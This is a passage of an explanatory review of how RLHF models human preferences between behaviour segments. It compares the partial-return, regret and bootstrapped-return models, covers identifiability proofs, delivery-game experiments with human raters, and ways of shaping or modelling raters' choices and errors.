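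Knox and colleagues proposed regret in 2022. It sums −A*, or V* − Q*, over the segment's actions, so it is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. Change in expected return is the rewards along the segment plus the expected return from its end, minus the expected return from its start. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat it as a separate model from regret.

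Marklund and Van Roy (2024) introduced the bootstrapped return in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Its V is the rater's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the optimal value V* instead and describes that term as anticipated reward.

If actions have predictable results, regret and change in expected return are the same quantity with opposite signs. In that case Q*(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + V*(s₁), so the regret of a two-step segment is

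[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)] = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁) − V*(s₂)

The value of the middle state cancels. The formula also implies that regret and partial return predict the same choices when both segments start in the same state and finish the task, because the start values cancel and the end values are zero. Bootstrapped return and partial return predict the same choices when both segments end in the same state.

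### The best behaviour or the usual behaviour

Regret uses the optimal advantage A*, so its standard stays fixed, whereas COACH expects live trainers to give A^π feedback, whose standard changes with the agent's policy. A fixed standard is more plausible here than in live training because a rater who sees only two clips may not know how the agent usually behaves. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge behaviour against alternatives they imagine, which makes regret a more natural interpretation of their choices than reward.

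Researchers define regret in different ways. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) defines negative regret as Q^π − V*, which takes into account what this particular learner will do next. For example, the dog that digs on the short path gets 4 there instead of 10. Suppose it usually takes the long way, worth 6. If it now turns onto the short path, A* is 0, because that turn is the best one. Q^π − V* is −6, because the dog will then dig and get 4 instead of 10. A^π is −2, because the dog would have got 6 by taking the long way as usual. Knox and colleagues use A*, and so do the results below.

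### Walking away, crashing and gambling

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows two segments from a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1. Both segments last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. The agent moves toward the goal in one segment and away from it in the other.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from the goal. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it needs three more, for a total of five. That is the lowest possible total, so the regret is 0. If it takes two steps away, it needs seven more, for a total of nine and a regret of 4. Partial return predicts that raters will split evenly between the two, while regret predicts that 98% of choices will favour the agent that heads for the goal. The models make different predictions in this way wherever the reward stays the same until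 the end, as in chess, go and football.

The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues gives a more dramatic example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, 0 against −5, because its clip ends before the crash. But it started out safe and can no longer avoid crashing, so its regret is 100. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0. Bootstrapped return also favours the second car, −5 against −100, if the rater can see the crash coming.

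Regret and bootstrapped return can disagree when segments start in different places. Suppose one dog starts ten steps from its house and takes two steps towards it, while another starts three steps away and takes one step back and one step forward. Each step gives a reward of −1. The first dog has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 2, so a rater who goes by regret tends to prefer the first. But the second dog has the higher bootstrapped return, −5 compared with −10, because it has only three steps left to go and the first has eight. Knox and colleagues also tested a bootstrapped return that uses V*, because they thought raters might ignore where a segment started.

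A gamble shows the difference between judging decisions and judging outcomes. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision.

| What the agent does | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles and wins | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Plays safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
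| Gambles and loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |

A rater who judges by regret rates the losing gamble as highly as the winning one, because the agent made the same good decision both times. A rater who judges by partial return or change in expected return puts the win first and the loss last. Such a rater would also prefer an agent that bought a lottery ticket and won to one that sensibly kept its money. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the interface can influence which they choose.

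### When unlimited choices settle the best behaviour

To test whether a model is identifiable, Knox and colleagues imagine a rater who follows it perfectly and compares every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. An algorithm then looks for the reward function and discount factor that best explain the choices. The model is identifiable if, for any task and segment length, every best explanation has the same set of optimal policies as the rater's own reward function and discount factor.

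Regret passes this test, and the proof takes four steps:

1. The algorithm can consider any reward function, including the rater's own, so the best explanation reproduces every choice probability exactly.
2. The rater picks the segment with less regret more than half the time. The choices therefore rank all segments by regret, and the learned reward function must give the same ranking as the rater's.
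3. Regret cannot fall below zero, and it is zero only if a segment contains no mistakes. An agent can choose a best action in any state, so mistake-free segments exist, and they are exactly the ones at the top of the ranking.
4. Every best action in every state appears in one of these segments. A policy is optimal if it uses only such actions, so the learned and true reward functions have the same optimal policies.

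The proof works for any rater, whether or not they follow the logistic rule, who picks the segment with lower regret more often than not and is indifferent when the regrets are equal. This includes a rater who never makes a mistake. The third step would fail if partial return replaced regret, because the segments with the most reward don't necessarily show the best action in every state.

### Three things partial return can miss

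In the gamble, a rater who compares partial returns and never makes a mistake always prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. They would make the same choices if the prize were 9 instead of 11, even though the gamble would then be worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. The algorithm therefore cannot learn which prize the rater has in mind, however much data it has.

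These choices show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, which determine whether a gamble is worthwhile. The choices of a rater who goes by regret would show whether it is, because that rater would prefer both gambling segments to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe one to both if the prize is 9. Change in expected return has the same weakness as partial return, because it also only ranks the outcomes.

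The problem can arise without any randomness. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −3, or in two steps with a reward of −1 each. A rater who compares single steps by partial return always prefers a −1 step to the −3 step. They would still prefer the smaller penalty if each of the two steps had a reward of −2, although the two-step route would then total −4 and finishing at once would be better.

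An algorithm can overcome this failure if raters make mistakes, since the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the options' values are. Under the logistic rule, a rater picks the safe option over a win about once in 60,000 choices if the prize is 11, and once in 8,000 if it is 9. If all the amounts were a tenth as large, the rater would pick the win 75% of the time for the larger prize and 71% for the smaller, a difference that an algorithm could detect with far less data.

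The repair works only if people make mistakes in the proportions that the algorithm assumes. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise an "undesirable crutch". For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also studies error-free choices.

Knox and colleagues tested the point with simulated raters on small grids where some cells held a gamble. Each model learned from 3,000 comparisons generated by that same model. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in every grid. The partial return model failed, with or without noise, in all ten grids where the gamble either won 1,000 or lost 50. In the ten grids where the gamble either won 100 or lost 1,000, the partial return model failed without noise but succeeded with it.

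Noise in the rater's choices doesn't help the algorithm detect an error that is the same for every reward. Adding a constant c to each step's reward raises the totals of two n-step segments by n × c each. The difference between them stays the same, so the rater's choices fit both reward functions equally well. But the added constant can change the best policy. If a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step makes each reward +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal forever.

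The constant does no harm if the task never ends, as in Knox and Stone's continuing maze, or if it always stops after a fixed number of steps. Knox and colleagues suggest that this failure of partial return may be part of the reason researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length.

Another repair is to let segments continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. Suppose one two-step segment reaches the goal on its first step and another doesn't reach it at all. If each step up to the end of the task has a reward of −1, their partial returns are −1 and −2, and the rater tends to prefer the segment that reaches the goal. If the reward is 1 instead, the partial returns are 1 and 2, and the rater tends to prefer the other segment, so the choice now distinguishes the two reward functions.

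In simulations on 100 random grids, Knox and colleagues found that the partial return model did worse without such segments, while the regret model seemed unaffected. The regret model doesn't need them because, if a constant added to the reward makes the goal worth avoiding, it also turns steps towards the goal into mistakes.

Adding the zeros assumes that people value the time after the end at zero, though. A robot's owner may not, if finishing one job frees the robot to start another useful one. Other researchers have fixed the constant by normalising the learned rewards or penalising large ones, but Knox and colleagues point out that those researchers don't discuss what this assumes about people's wishes.

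One-step segments cause a further problem, because their partial return is just the first reward and contains no information about the discount factor γ. In Shah and colleagues' example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. A rater who compares the first steps by partial return prefers going right whatever γ is. Regret includes the later rewards, so a rater who compares by regret prefers going left at γ = 0.9, where going right has a regret of 3, and going right at γ = 0.5, where going left has a regret of 1.

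A designer can supply the discount factor γ separately, but nobody can observe the one a rater has in mind. Psychologists and economists have also found that people typically don't discount the future by a constant factor. This matters in practice because the best-known applications of RLHF to language models use segments of length 1.

### What regret leaves open

The identifiability result for regret covers the set of optimal policies, but the reward function itself can remain unknown. For example, a reward function whose reward at every step is A*, such as −4 for taking the long way round at the junction, gives every segment the same regret as the original reward function, so choices based on regret cannot distinguish the two.

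The two reward functions could lead to different behaviour if the dog's surroundings changed. If someone built a bridge that made the long way the quickest route, the dog would take it under the original reward function, because that function is based on the penalty for walking and the reward at the end. With A* as the reward, the long way would still carry a penalty of 4, so the dog would take the short path.

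Marklund and Van Roy prove that reward functions with the same advantages rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones, as long as the environment keeps working in the same way. Skalse and colleagues find more generally that several reward functions can often fit comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data.

### Does the rater know what the best behaviour is?

To judge by regret, a rater has to recognise the best action in every situation. That takes knowledge of how the environment works as well as of what they want. Knox and colleagues accept that assuming raters can do this is less realistic when they lack expertise. They compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate optimal or near-optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy object that one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people cannot make well themselves.

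They illustrate the danger with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. In one segment the robot moves one step left, to the edge of the grid, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. A rater who understands the grid may prefer the second, although it incurs twice the penalty. But a rater who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, as in some video games, will see the step left as a shortcut and prefer it. An algorithm that assumes regret and has a correct model of the grid can only account for this choice by inferring a large reward on the left, so it teaches the robot to go there.

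An algorithm that assumes people compare bootstrapped returns learns r and V separately, so it can explain the choice by a high V at the left edge while r still rewards only the treasure. Similarly, a chess fan may prefer segments in which the agent captures the opponent's queen. The algorithm should infer that the fan expects a capture to lead to a win, not that they value captures in themselves. Comparisons between segments that end in the same state help separate r from V, because V cancels and any remaining preference must come from r.

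Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function expresses the rater's preferences over endless futures. They also assume that the rater prefers a segment exactly when the rater prefers the future they imagine after it, based on a fixed idea of how the agent and the environment will behave. They prove that, under these assumptions, if r and V together reproduce all the rater's preferences, r expresses what the rater wants, even if the imagined future is wrong.

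In a test on a grid of 25 cells, two simulated raters wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the raters' estimates of the future were larger, and faster when both segments ended in the same state.

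These results don't fully answer the objection. The raters in the test were programs that followed the model exactly. The theorem also concerns futures that never end, so it avoids the problem of the added constant. The protection against false beliefs depends on the rater using bootstrapped return. If a rater with false beliefs judges by regret instead, an algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return also learns the wrong reward function, because it treats the rater's mistaken advantages as rewards. It does recover the right reward function from a rater who judges by partial return, since that is the special case in which V is always zero.

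In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume less of the rater. They score a segment by adding the discounted rewards before its last step to an estimate of Q^π for the last step, where π is the policy that produced the clips. The rater only has to predict how the agent on the screen would continue, and can find clues to that in the clips.

This makes the choice depend on the learner's policy again. If a rater compares two single actions from the same state, the difference between their scores is the difference in A^π. A rater who knows that the dog will dig on the short path would prefer the long way, by 6 to 4, whereas one who judges by regret would still prefer the turn onto the short path. The robot experiments with SP3O don't show whether people can make such forecasts, because a program generated the choices and looked up the rewards that followed.

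The regret model doesn't require raters to calculate regret exactly. Its identifiability proof only requires them to pick the segment with less regret more often than not. Knox and colleagues also designed the game in their study so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best behaviour, and regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

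Designers can also teach raters to use regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate it as the change in expected return in a simple delivery game, and let them practise with feedback. Their choices in the game matched the regret model more closely than those of an untrained group. When the researchers taught regret in one game and collected choices in another with different rewards, the training had no significant effect, although training in partial return did carry over. The researchers suspect that using a demanding rule in a new game tired people, because those who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate and to follow the model than those who had learned partial return.

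## Which comparison model fits the choices people make?

Raters would not need training to choose by regret if they already did so. To test this, researchers need to know what people want before looking at their choices, because an odd choice might only mean that someone wants something unusual. Knox and colleagues taught people a game, including the value of everything in it, and then asked which of two stretches of play they preferred.

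### The delivery game

A van moves one cell at a time across a ten-by-ten map. An ordinary road cell costs $1 and a brick one $2. A coin adds $1, which at best cancels the cost of the road, and a roadblock costs another $1. The drive ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which loses $50.

People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned that the aim was to make as much money as possible. They practised on small maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove the van twice on the map used in the study. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short recorded paths and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers.

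They deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree. Suppose one van drives over a coin while moving three cells away from the destination, and another drives over three ordinary cells towards it. The first van has spent a net $2 and the second $3, so partial return favours the first. Regret favours the second, which is now much closer to the $50 at the destination.

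Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 participants for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a path in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. Hitting a sheep counts against a path under both models, so the filter doesn't obviously favour either one. But it removed about two-thirds of the participants, and those who remained were probably better than most at seeing where a path was heading, a skill raters need to judge by regret.

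### How well each model predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues gave each model the true rewards and fitted a single number, which set how strongly a difference in dollars affected people's choices. They then calculated the average penalty, −log P, on choices they had not used for fitting. The last column below shows this penalty as the probability the model typically gave to the choice a person made.

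| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, rewards and end | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Some of this is unavoidable because an answer of "same" counts as half a vote for each path, which gives any model a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69 on that answer. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers did not improve any of the models.

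A separate analysis shows more directly that partial return doesn't fully account for people's choices. The researchers looked first at pairs in which one path had earned exactly $1 less than the other, then at pairs with a $2 difference. Partial return predicts the same split of choices for every pair within each group. People's choices still correlated with the change in the van's prospects between the start and the end of the path, with a correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

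The model in the last row of the table gives separate weights to the value of the starting position, the rewards along the way and the value of the final position. In a game without chance events, regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return to 0, 1 and 0. The weights that best fitted people's choices were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People seem to have given the van's final position almost as much weight as the money it made on the way, but they gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires.

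Knox and colleagues point out that these weights are closer to those of regret than to those of partial return. They are also about halfway between the weights of regret and those of bootstrapped return, which ignores the starting position and has weights of 0, 1 and 1. Regret and bootstrapped return gave different predictions for the dogs that started at different distances from the house. If the weights from the delivery game applied to those dogs, and each step cost $1, a rater would pick the dog that dithers near the door, which is the choice bootstrapped return predicts, about 58% of the time.

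### What agents learned from the choices

The researchers also learned reward functions from the choices and tested the resulting driving. They scored it on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. To see how much data each model needed, they divided the preferences into equal parts and learned from each part separately.

With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant at every sample size tested except the smallest (p = 0.076 with about 18 preferences). In this game, the main practical benefit of the regret model was that it needed fewer preferences from people.

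Partial return did this well only because the researchers had helped it. Their first batch contained 1,437 of the 1,812 preferences. Trained on all of these, the regret model scored 0.999, while the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. No pair in this batch contained paths that ended after different numbers of moves, so under partial return the choices gave no evidence of whether an extra move was good or bad. The van could therefore wrongly learn that moving earns reward and keep driving instead of going to its destination.

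Knox and colleagues collected the second batch solely to help the partial return model. It included pairs in which one path ended early. When they removed only those pairs from the full dataset, the score fell back to −12.7. The problem of the added constant therefore also arises with choices made by people, so a designer who assumes partial return has to choose especially carefully which pairs to show.

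The model with separate weights predicted people's choices best, but the rewards learned with regret led to driving that was as good or better at every sample size. Regret also matched or beat the bootstrapped return calculated with V*. When the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same prices, regret's advantage over partial return was less clear, and the difference was not significant (p > 0.2).

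### How far the result reaches

The delivery game may suit the regret model particularly well. Many moves cost the same, so partial return often differs little between paths that end before the van arrives anywhere. The instructions to make as much money as possible may also have encouraged people to think about the rest of the drive. Finally, the game assigned the rewards, and people may judge differently when they apply their own preferences, for example to a robot in their kitchen.

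The way people learned the game could also have made them think about regret when they later compared paths. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed Knox and colleagues' teaching procedure in one experiment. Everyone in it, including the control group, saw each path's regret while practising, labelled "opportunity cost".

The control groups in their other experiments help address this concern. While practising, people in these groups saw only the "score so far", which is partial return, and then answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" An error-free version of regret predicted 69% and 70% of the choices in two such groups, compared with 54% and 55% for partial return. The results were similar in a spaceship game, where players lost 5 or 15 points per move, before counting any gold or junk, and 100 for hitting the worst obstacle. Regret predicted 73% of the control group's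 choices in that game, and partial return predicted 60%.

These groups had only nine or ten people each, the games were similar to the delivery game, and four researchers worked on both studies. Both paths in a pair also started from the same cell, so the value of the start cancelled out and regret made the same predictions as the bootstrapped return with V*. The results therefore support the idea that people look beyond the end of a segment, but not the more specific one that they compare its decisions with the best ones available.

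One version of bootstrapped return uses the rater's own expectations, which may be mistaken. Nobody appears to have tested this version on people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left it for future work. Assmus and colleagues cite the delivery study as evidence that the end of a segment matters, but that study did not test the kind of forecast their model assumes.

### When some moments count for more

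Partial return and regret both add up a segment's steps with equal weight, but people may give some steps more weight than others. For example, a viewer might forget most of a robot's walk but remember the moment it fell.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop the assumption of equal weights. They score a segment of H steps as

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Here r_t is a reward that can depend on everything in the segment up to step t, and w_t is a weight for the importance of that step. The weights depend on the whole segment, including later steps, and add up to 1. A neural network learns the rewards and weights from people's choices, using the logistic choice rule. If the weights are equal and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the model reduces to partial return, apart from a scale factor.

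Suppose one three-step segment has rewards of −1, −1 and −1, and another has 0, 0 and −3. Partial return treats them as equal. If the rater gives the worst moment in the second segment a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, that segment scores −1.8. The first segment scores −1 whatever the weights are, so the rater picks it about 69% of the time.

Kim and colleagues collected comparisons from people for three kinds of simulated robot task. They trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, using the rewards each model had learned from the same comparisons. The table gives average scores over eight runs. Scores for the robot arm are success rates, and scores for the other tasks use the benchmarks' normalised scale.

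| Task | Partial return | Rewards that depend on history | History and importance weights | The task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The full model did best on average in all three kinds of task, with by far its largest lead in the maze. Results varied widely between runs in some tasks, and the margin for the robot arm was small. The model that used only history also had a different type of network, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

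These scores measure how well the agents performed, so they are only indirect evidence about how people choose. Regret was not among the models compared, and it could explain some of the same choices. A stumble that does no immediate harm but ruins what comes next would be important under either model. The two models would make different predictions about a dramatic moment that does no lasting harm, such as when a robot wobbles badly and recovers. An experiment with clips of such moments could show whether people weigh moments by how striking they are or by what they lead to.

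Kim and colleagues use the weights w_t only to explain the choices, and train the agent with r_t alone as the reward at each step. This treats the weights as part of how people judge a clip rather than part of what they want, which seems sensible if a vivid moment is just easier to remember. If people actually care more about some moments than others, r_t alone has to capture that.

### Fitting people to the model

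Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit a target model. They used three methods: showing people the relevant score, training them to use it, and changing the question. The table shows how many of each group's choices an error-free version of the target model predicted. The last two rows come from a version of the game with chance events.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People in treated and control groups | Control group | Treated group |
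|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the score | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the score | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
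| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded the question, with chance events | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded the question, with chance events | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the score had a large effect, although nobody told them to use it. The partial return group saw how much each path had earned. The regret group saw the best possible total from the start, the best total still possible after the path, and the difference between them. For both models, the choices also produced better reward functions than the control group's did. But a designer who could display these numbers would already know the reward function and would not need to ask anyone. The experiment is useful mainly for showing how easily the information on the screen can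 change people's answers.

A designer can train people without knowing the reward in the task where those people will later make their choices. The lessons in calculating the score included a worked example and two sets of six practice pairs with feedback. Between the sets, people learned what to ignore. For example, the partial return group was told not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to earn more later. Both groups followed their target model significantly more closely than the control group did (p < 0.01).

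The group trained in partial return nevertheless produced poor reward functions. Most pairs in this experiment were random three-move paths, and too few showed one path ending before the other. The answers therefore could not determine the added constant, even though the raters followed the rule. The researchers tested this explanation by adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early. Partial return then led to near-optimal driving more often. Getting people to follow a model is of limited use if the resulting answers lack information the algorithm needs.

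Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue for the failure of regret training to carry over to a new game, the spaceship game. People trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also rated their ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The control group was already choosing largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest training people's intuition for good decisions instead of having them do calculations.

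Even so, the group trained in regret produced better reward functions in the new game than the control group. The percentage of correctly predicted choices may not reflect such a difference, because the algorithm learns more from some choices than from others.

The easiest method is to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, although both new questions led to better reward functions. The researchers chose the wording by voting among themselves, so other questions might work better.

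All of the experiments except the one that displayed scores were small, and the significance tests treated each choice as a separate observation. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so 50 choices from each of ten people provide less independent evidence than one choice from each of 500 people. The large changes after training are convincing enough, but one or two unusual raters could have produced some of the smaller differences.

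### When luck plays a part

The original delivery game had no chance events, so the change in expected return made the same predictions as regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated the two models by adding tunnels to the map. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, with no penalty. Entering is a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Regret depends only on the choice to enter, whereas the change in expected return also depends on where the van comes out.

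In the control group, the change in expected return predicted 67.8% of the choices and regret predicted 65.9%. That gap is about ten choices out of about 500, made by ten people, which is too small to show whether people judge decisions or results. Regret's success in the delivery study is therefore equally good evidence for the change in expected return.

The new questions did not separate the two models either. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them think about where the van ended up. This did not significantly move their choices towards the change in expected return, but it unintentionally moved them towards regret, so designers can't assume that raters will interpret a question as intended. The question about better decision-making had no significant effect. The rewards learned from that group's answers were better than the control group's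 in large samples but no better, or worse, in small ones.

### Better measurement or words in the rater's mouth?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This distinction is reasonable. A rater can honestly say that the car about to hit a wall has the better immediate outcome, because it hasn't crashed yet, and that its driver made the worse decisions. A rater asked "Which do you prefer?" has to guess which judgment to give, so a more precise question could make the answer easier to interpret. They also suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since partial return captures that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret captures whether buying the ticket was a good idea.

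Precise instructions can also lead people to give answers they would not have given without them. In the training experiment, people in the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times in 500 comparisons. Those trained in regret did so nine times, and those trained in partial return three times. Training may have helped people see differences they would otherwise have missed, or given them a rule to apply where they had no preference.

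People also found the regret rule more natural than the partial return rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in regret rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3 on average, while those trained in partial return rated theirs at 4.2. People in the partial return group often chose paths they did not think were better. An algorithm could still learn from their answers what they valued at each step, but only if it modeled their choices using the rule they were following. If it treated their answers as opinions about good driving, it would learn something they did not believe.

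The researchers had set the rewards in these games, so they could check whether training had distorted the result. They could also rule out that training had just taught people the prices better. If it had, the same group should have fitted both models best, but each model best fitted the group trained to use it. A company that asks people about their own wishes has no true reward function to compare with the answers, so it could not easily tell whether training had clarified their preferences or changed them.

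D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. They note that raters are told what counts as good before they answer, and that developers then filter out or merge disagreements. They find current practice weak by the standards of survey research in several ways, including whether questions measure what they are supposed to and how developers define the population the raters represent.

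The delivery study describes only the 50 of its 143 players who understood the game. This is reasonable for testing a theory of choice, but a product trained only on the answers of people who passed a quiz would reflect a narrower group than its users.

People's answers can also depend on what they think the answers will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people answered differently when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm they thought it should have. Asking a neutral question would not remove this effect. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* calls for much more openness about how developers choose and instruct raters, which would at least let outsiders see what the raters were responding to.

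How much instruction is acceptable also depends on why raters are asked for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority as models of what raters contribute. If raters are extending a designer's judgment to new cases, it is appropriate to teach them the designer's rule. If their answers are evidence about which behaviour is better, training helps as long as it makes the answers more accurate. But if raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, a designer who trains them to prefer certain answers takes away some of that authority.

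## What must be assumed about the rater's knowledge, errors and disagreements?

An algorithm receives only a rater's answers, and a surprising answer can have several causes. In the delivery game, a rater who chooses the van driving away from its destination may have pressed the wrong button, misread the map or expected the van to turn round. In a task without assigned rewards, the rater may also want something unusual. Each cause requires a different correction to the learned reward, so a feedback model needs assumptions about the rater as well as a score for the behaviour.

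### How often people slip

The choice model of Jeon and colleagues represents all rater error with one number, the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the difference between the options' scores. If the better of two options leads by 1, the rater picks it 52% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and almost always at β = 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Jeon and colleagues justify the model by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random distribution that fits what is known. This justification makes the model a reasonable default, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

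A designer cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards using choices alone, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A designer who uses one kind of feedback and lets the rewards take any scale can usually set β to 1 without harm. The value of β matters once something else fixes the scale, such as a prior belief about the size of the rewards or a second kind of feedback about the same rewards.

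In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted β instead of assuming it. They gave a person a known reward function to pursue, collected the person's feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function. In simulations on small grids, each simulated person answered five questions about each of four known reward functions and five about the unknown one. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the usual default of 1 when the simulated people made many mistakes.

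Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the first of two clips scores 2 higher than the second under the true goal and 2 lower under a false one, and the rater picks the second clip by mistake. This multiplies the odds of the false goal by e^(2β), which is 1.2 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 5. If the rater never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β, so a low estimate mainly makes the learner less confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to choose a low estimate.

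This advice is less safe when the algorithm also decides what to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). An algorithm that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions poorly because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, the most informative kind depended on its value. Demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β, since an unreliable person has many more ways to go wrong in a demonstration.

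Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, where people were close to optimal. Seven people are too few to show typical values of β, but the result suggests that one value won't suit every interface.

### Mistakes that do not average out

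Under the logistic rule, each choice is drawn independently, so random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. A rater with a fixed misconception, however, makes the same mistake each time. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations by simulated people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, but not by those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where fitting β helped, an algorithm that knew the exact bias often did much better.

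*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models systematic mistakes directly and adapts to a person's habits over a short episode. In the paper's experiments, the model predicted people's behaviour better than the logistic rule did. The experiments did not test whether it improves the rewards an algorithm learns.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object more broadly to using the same fixed model for everyone. They argue that feedback depends on the person, the setting and what has happened so far. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and either may get tired. They also criticise a benchmark that simulates mistaken and short-sighted raters without basing them on human data. They offer research questions rather than a rival formula, and accept that more realistic models would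 probably make learning harder. They identify what the logistic rule leaves out, but not which omissions matter most.

### Do ratings tell more than good-or-bad labels?

A rater who gives the three routes at the junction scores of 2, 6 and 10 tells the learner more than one who calls the first two bad and the third good. The extra detail helps only if the scores are reliable enough.

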